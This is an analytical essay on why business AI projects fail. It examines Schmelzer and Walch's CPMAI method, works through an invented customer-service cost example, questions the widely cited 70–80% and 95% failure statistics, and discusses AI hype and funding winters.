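In an interview for Cora Systems' *Emerging Trends in AI* (2022), Schmelzer said that AI projects fail because of people and process, not technology, "almost every single time". If so, companies can avoid most disappointments by choosing projects more carefully and doing the work in a better order. Schmelzer and Walch offer a list of mistakes, which they discussed in their podcast's AI Failure Series, and a procedure, CPMAI, for avoiding them.

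### Five mistakes and their remedies

One mistake is to run an AI project like any other software project, which AI Today discusses in *AI Failure Series- AI projects are NOT like traditional software development projects*. In a podcast interview from about 2021, Radical AI's *What causes AI to fail?*, Schmelzer gave the example of a Goldman Sachs credit card that set different credit limits for spouses. The approval function worked, so a software team could have considered it finished, but Schmelzer blamed the data behind it. The remedy is to plan the project around its data and keep paying to update the data and the model after launch.

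A project can also work but cost more than it returns. On the AI Today Podcast, returns include savings in time and staff as well as money. Schmelzer and Walch advise estimating the return first and comparing AI with simpler options. In the TechTarget webinar *Piloting machine learning projects through harsh headwinds*, Walch said that hiring a person is sometimes easier, cheaper and faster, and that an ordinary program is better for repetitive tasks with fixed rules.

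Other projects fail because nobody worked out how people would use the system, which the AI Today Podcast calls a real-world mismatch. Walch told Radical AI that Pepper, a SoftBank robot, struggled to understand customers in a British grocery shop because of background noise. The remedy is a pilot, which tests the system on a real problem, with real data, in the place where people will use it. Schmelzer distinguishes this from a proof of concept, which shows only that the technology can do a task.

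In December 2021 the AI Today Podcast warned against believing vendors. Walch is wary of companies that claim their product can do five, ten or fifteen different things. Schmelzer and Walch tell buyers to research a product and check that it fits the project's needs.

Walch and Schmelzer's remedy for overpromising, which had its own episode later that month, is "Think big. Start small. Iterate often." They want the first version to solve one problem well and each later version to have its own measurable success. Schmelzer said Tesla, for example, could have promised automatic lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control, which were both achievable, and left out full self-driving.

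### CPMAI's six phases

CPMAI adapts CRISP-DM, a late-1990s procedure for data-mining projects. It also borrows from Agile, a method in which software teams build in short rounds and revise their plans after each one. TechTarget's *Cognilytica expands on CRISP DM model for AI project management* adds that CPMAI draws on a Microsoft method from 2016.

Early on, the team answers nine questions, which Schmelzer compares to traffic lights that must all be green. The three business questions are whether the problem is clear, whether people will change how they work, and whether the result would matter. The three data questions are whether the data measures the right thing, whether there is enough of it, and whether it is good enough. The last three are whether the company has the technology, whether the model can train and run fast enough, and whether it can run where people need it. Schmelzer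 says a single "no" makes the project very difficult or almost impossible.

Walch and Schmelzer (2025), in *6 Phases to Run a Successful AI Project*, divide the work into six phases, and teams can return to an earlier phase when they learn something new. In a longer description, *PMI-CPMAI™* (2025), they give an explicit stopping rule only for the first phase, telling teams to pause if they can't define the business value. The checks they list for the other phases imply similar questions:

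1. Business understanding: what problem would this solve, and is AI the right tool for it?
2. Data understanding: do the necessary data exist, and can the team get them?
3. Data preparation: can the team clean and label the data at a price the project can bear?
4. Model development: can a model reach the project's targets on data it has not seen before?
5. Model evaluation: does it meet the business's needs, with tolerable errors and no serious ethical or legal problems?
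6. Model operationalisation, or putting the model into use: does it still earn its keep as conditions change?

The first phase also includes deciding what would count as success or failure. This may be the most useful step in the procedure, because it is much harder to be honest about a target after spending the budget.

### An invented example

Suppose an online shop receives 100,000 routine enquiries a year, and each costs $5 in staff time. An AI assistant that answered them all would save up to $500,000. The assistant costs $200,000 a year, including a share of the cost of building it. Each wrong answer costs another $20 on average, in staff time and refunds. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, then:

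annual saving = $500,000 − $200,000 − (100,000 × $20 × *e*) = $300,000 − $2,000,000*e*

The project saves nothing if 15% of answers are wrong. In phase 1, the shop decides that the project must save at least $100,000 a year, so no more than 10% of answers can be wrong.

In phase 2 the team finds plenty of old emails but no record of which replies were correct, so experienced staff have to check a sample. In phase 3 they remove replies that describe an old returns policy. The model they build in phase 4 gets only 4% of tidy test questions wrong. At that error rate, it would save $220,000.

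Phase 5 is a pilot with 1,000 real customers, who misspell things and ask two questions at once. The assistant gets 120 of them wrong. At that 12% error rate, the saving is $60,000, which is below the target. With 1,000 customers, the true error rate is probably between 10% and 14%. If the shop had tried only 100 customers and found 12 errors, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 7% to 20%, meaning anything from a $160,000 saving to a $100,000 loss.

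The team then limits the assistant to the 70,000 simplest enquiries, and its error rate in a second pilot is 3%. The shop would save $108,000 if the running costs stayed the same, so it goes ahead. In phase 6 it keeps checking samples of answers, because another change in returns policy could make many of them wrong. The saving now disappears at an error rate of about 11%, because the cost is spread over fewer enquiries.

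The project has met the target from phase 1. But if its manager had promised the board $500,000, the same results would look like a failure.

### Where the 70% to 80% figure comes from

Schmelzer told Radical AI that projects fail when their results fall short of what the organisation expected, or when the organisation abandons them. By this definition, a company can lower its failure rate by expecting less. Following Schmelzer's advice can also raise the rate, because a weak project that a team stops after an honest pilot counts as abandoned.

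A high failure rate doesn't necessarily mean wasted money, either. If a company runs ten pilots at $50,000 each and abandons nine, its failure rate is 90%. If the tenth saves $300,000 a year, its savings cover the cost of all ten in 20 months.

Schmelzer and Walch have repeated the figure of 70% to 80% for years without tracing it to a count of projects. The AI Today episode on software development attributed it to "various sources". In AI Today's *Why “Move Fast and Break Things” Doesn’t Work for AI* (2024), it became the share of projects "failing to meet their objectives". By December 2024, Schmelzer and Walch were writing, without citing a source, that 70% to 80% of AI projects fail.

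The claim that 70–80% of AI projects fail may come from two older figures, though neither supports it. AIwire (2019) reported a Gartner prediction that 85% of AI projects in the next few years would fail to produce results. This was a forecast, so it could not show how many had failed. InformationWeek's *4 Critical Questions to Ask Before Starting an AI Project* (2020) cites a survey by MIT Sloan and the consultancy BCG in which 65% of companies reported no value from their AI projects. The survey counted companies, and a company with no value so far may have several projects still under way.

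### What RAND found

The research organisation RAND cited a similar figure, 80%, from other people's research, as the technology news site ITPro points out, but people often credit the figure to RAND itself. RAND interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail, and did not measure how often they fail.

The interviews are still useful as evidence about causes. RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) traces failures in industry to leaders, technical staff, poor data, too little investment in infrastructure, and immature technology. Its recommendations include understanding AI's limits and focusing on the problem instead of the technology. Apart from immature technology, these points are close to Schmelzer and Walch's list. UQ Business School's *Question the hype* describes a review of published accounts of failure that also blamed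 strategy, processes and people more than data science.

Neither study compared failed projects with similar successful ones, so vague goals and messy data may be just as common in projects that succeed. RAND's interviewees build models for a living, and may be more likely to blame managers than themselves.

RAND and CPMAI differ on the pace of work. RAND recommends committing each team to one problem for at least a year, and ITPro lists Agile development among the reasons projects fail. Schmelzer told TechTarget's audience that a team can complete a useful machine-learning project in a two-week round. A team could spend a year on one problem and still work in short rounds. But if cleaning the data takes three months, a team that promises a useful result every two weeks is overpromising.

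### What the 95% figure measures

The best-known recent figure comes from Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, a preliminary report from MIT's Project NANDA. Between January and June 2025, they reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences. They counted a specialised AI tool as a success only if users or executives credited it with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit.

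According to their figures, 60% of organisations had evaluated specialised tools, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had succeeded with one. The other 95% therefore include organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the failure rate was 75%. General-purpose chatbots did much better. Half of organisations had piloted them and 40% had put them into use successfully, a success rate of about 80% among those that ran pilots.

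Challapally and colleagues also define the 5% inconsistently, as the share of pilots "extracting millions in value", the share of custom tools that reach production, and the share of enterprises with AI built into their work at scale. Estrada (2025), reporting for Fortune, described it as the share of pilots that achieve rapid revenue growth. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations, 5% is only two or three of them. Large companies also took nine months or more to get from a pilot to full use, longer than the whole research period, so some apparent failures may have been unfinished pilots.

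Walch writes in a Fortune commentary that the report found fewer than 20% of enterprise systems got beyond the pilot stage, but the report gives 20% as the share that reached a pilot.

Like Schmelzer and Walch, Challapally and colleagues blame failures on a poor fit with daily work. But they think the main barrier is that most generative AI tools don't retain feedback or improve with use, a technical limit that no project manager can remove. They also found that partnerships with outside suppliers succeeded twice as often as in-house projects, so a company that took the warning about vendors as a reason to build everything itself might do worse.

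To measure the failure rate, researchers would have to follow a representative sample of projects from approval to a fixed date and judge each against targets written down at the start. No such study seems to have appeared in 2026.

### Who has tested CPMAI?

Cognilytica used to sell CPMAI training. PMI now sells it, with a 21-hour preparation course and a 120-question exam. Several of the articles that give the advice end by promoting the training. High failure rates help sell it, so Schmelzer and Walch have little reason to question a figure like 70–80%.

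Nobody appears to have published an independent test of whether CPMAI makes projects more likely to succeed. PMI's *How to Avoid AI Project Failure* says that Fortune 1000 companies and government agencies use the method, which shows demand for it but not whether it works. PMI's *Why CPMAI Matters in AI Projects* features an executive who recommends it on PMI's own podcast. Even if certified managers had better results, those results would be hard to interpret, because companies that pay for training may also have better data and larger budgets. A fairer test would randomly assign similar projects to CPMAI or to a company's usual method, and count how many projects each group stopped early.

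A commercial interest doesn't make the advice wrong, and organizations with nothing to gain from CPMAI give much the same advice. The Canada School of Public Service has a scorecard for checking whether a team has diagnosed a specific problem and whether AI is the right tool. CSIRO's *Evaluating and prioritising AI projects*, a checklist from Australia's national research agency, covers users' needs, changes to daily work and monitoring after launch. This agreement makes the basic advice more credible, but it isn't evidence that CPMAI works better than a free checklist.

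### Could better projects prevent a winter?

Even if the advice works, it may not protect the field. Congress was not reacting to badly run company projects when it restricted military research funding in 1973, and a well-run pilot won't reassure a lender who fears there are too many data centres. A manager can follow every phase of CPMAI and still lose the budget when the company's share price falls.

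The best reply is that well-run projects leave more customers satisfied enough to keep paying for AI after a market crash. But this protection is limited. If the invented shop's supplier had used investors' money to keep prices low, it might have to charge more after the crash, and an increase of $108,000 a year would wipe out the shop's saving.

Walch and Schmelzer call overpromising a choice, but a vendor who makes modest promises may lose the contract to one who doesn't. Training project managers helps buyers resist exaggerated claims but does much less to stop vendors from making them. Schmelzer's advice is therefore better suited to protecting a company's budget than to preventing an AI winter.

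### Is hype really a problem of accuracy?

Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) argue in *Deconstructing AI Hype* that hype helps to entrench AI by concentrating power and resources in the industry, spreading AI rapidly through many sectors, and leaving the public with little say over where the technology goes. They reject the idea that hype is harmful mainly because it is inaccurate, so they think teaching people what AI can and can't do is the wrong response. They recommend "contestation", which means undermining the legitimacy of the people who promote hype and organising collectively for other ways of developing AI.

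This is a serious challenge to Schmelzer's advice, because accurate promises can entrench AI too. If CPMAI works, it will help companies adopt AI more smoothly. The shop's assistant could pass every check and still make the shop more dependent on a large AI supplier, without the customers having any say.

One reply is that literacy and political action can work together. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) also argues that confusion about AI serves technology companies' interests, but it proposes better technical literacy alongside regulation, accountability for institutions and democratic input. A manager who understands AI's limits can refuse to buy a system that doesn't work, and CPMAI's first phase explicitly allows for that. Schmelzer has also raised questions of power, telling Radical AI that people should not trust companies like Facebook and might be unable to opt out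 of AI in health or finance. Still, CPMAI leaves the decision to the organisation running the project, with no equivalent of a public vote or a regulator's veto.

Schmelzer expects hype to end in disappointment and lost funding, while Chowdhary and colleagues think it makes the industry harder to dislodge. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) suggests how both could be right, since it says hype creates attention and urgency but also helped bring on the earlier winters. Hype could attract enough money to build AI into offices and public services before the disappointment arrives. Investors might then lose heavily while the systems stayed in use.
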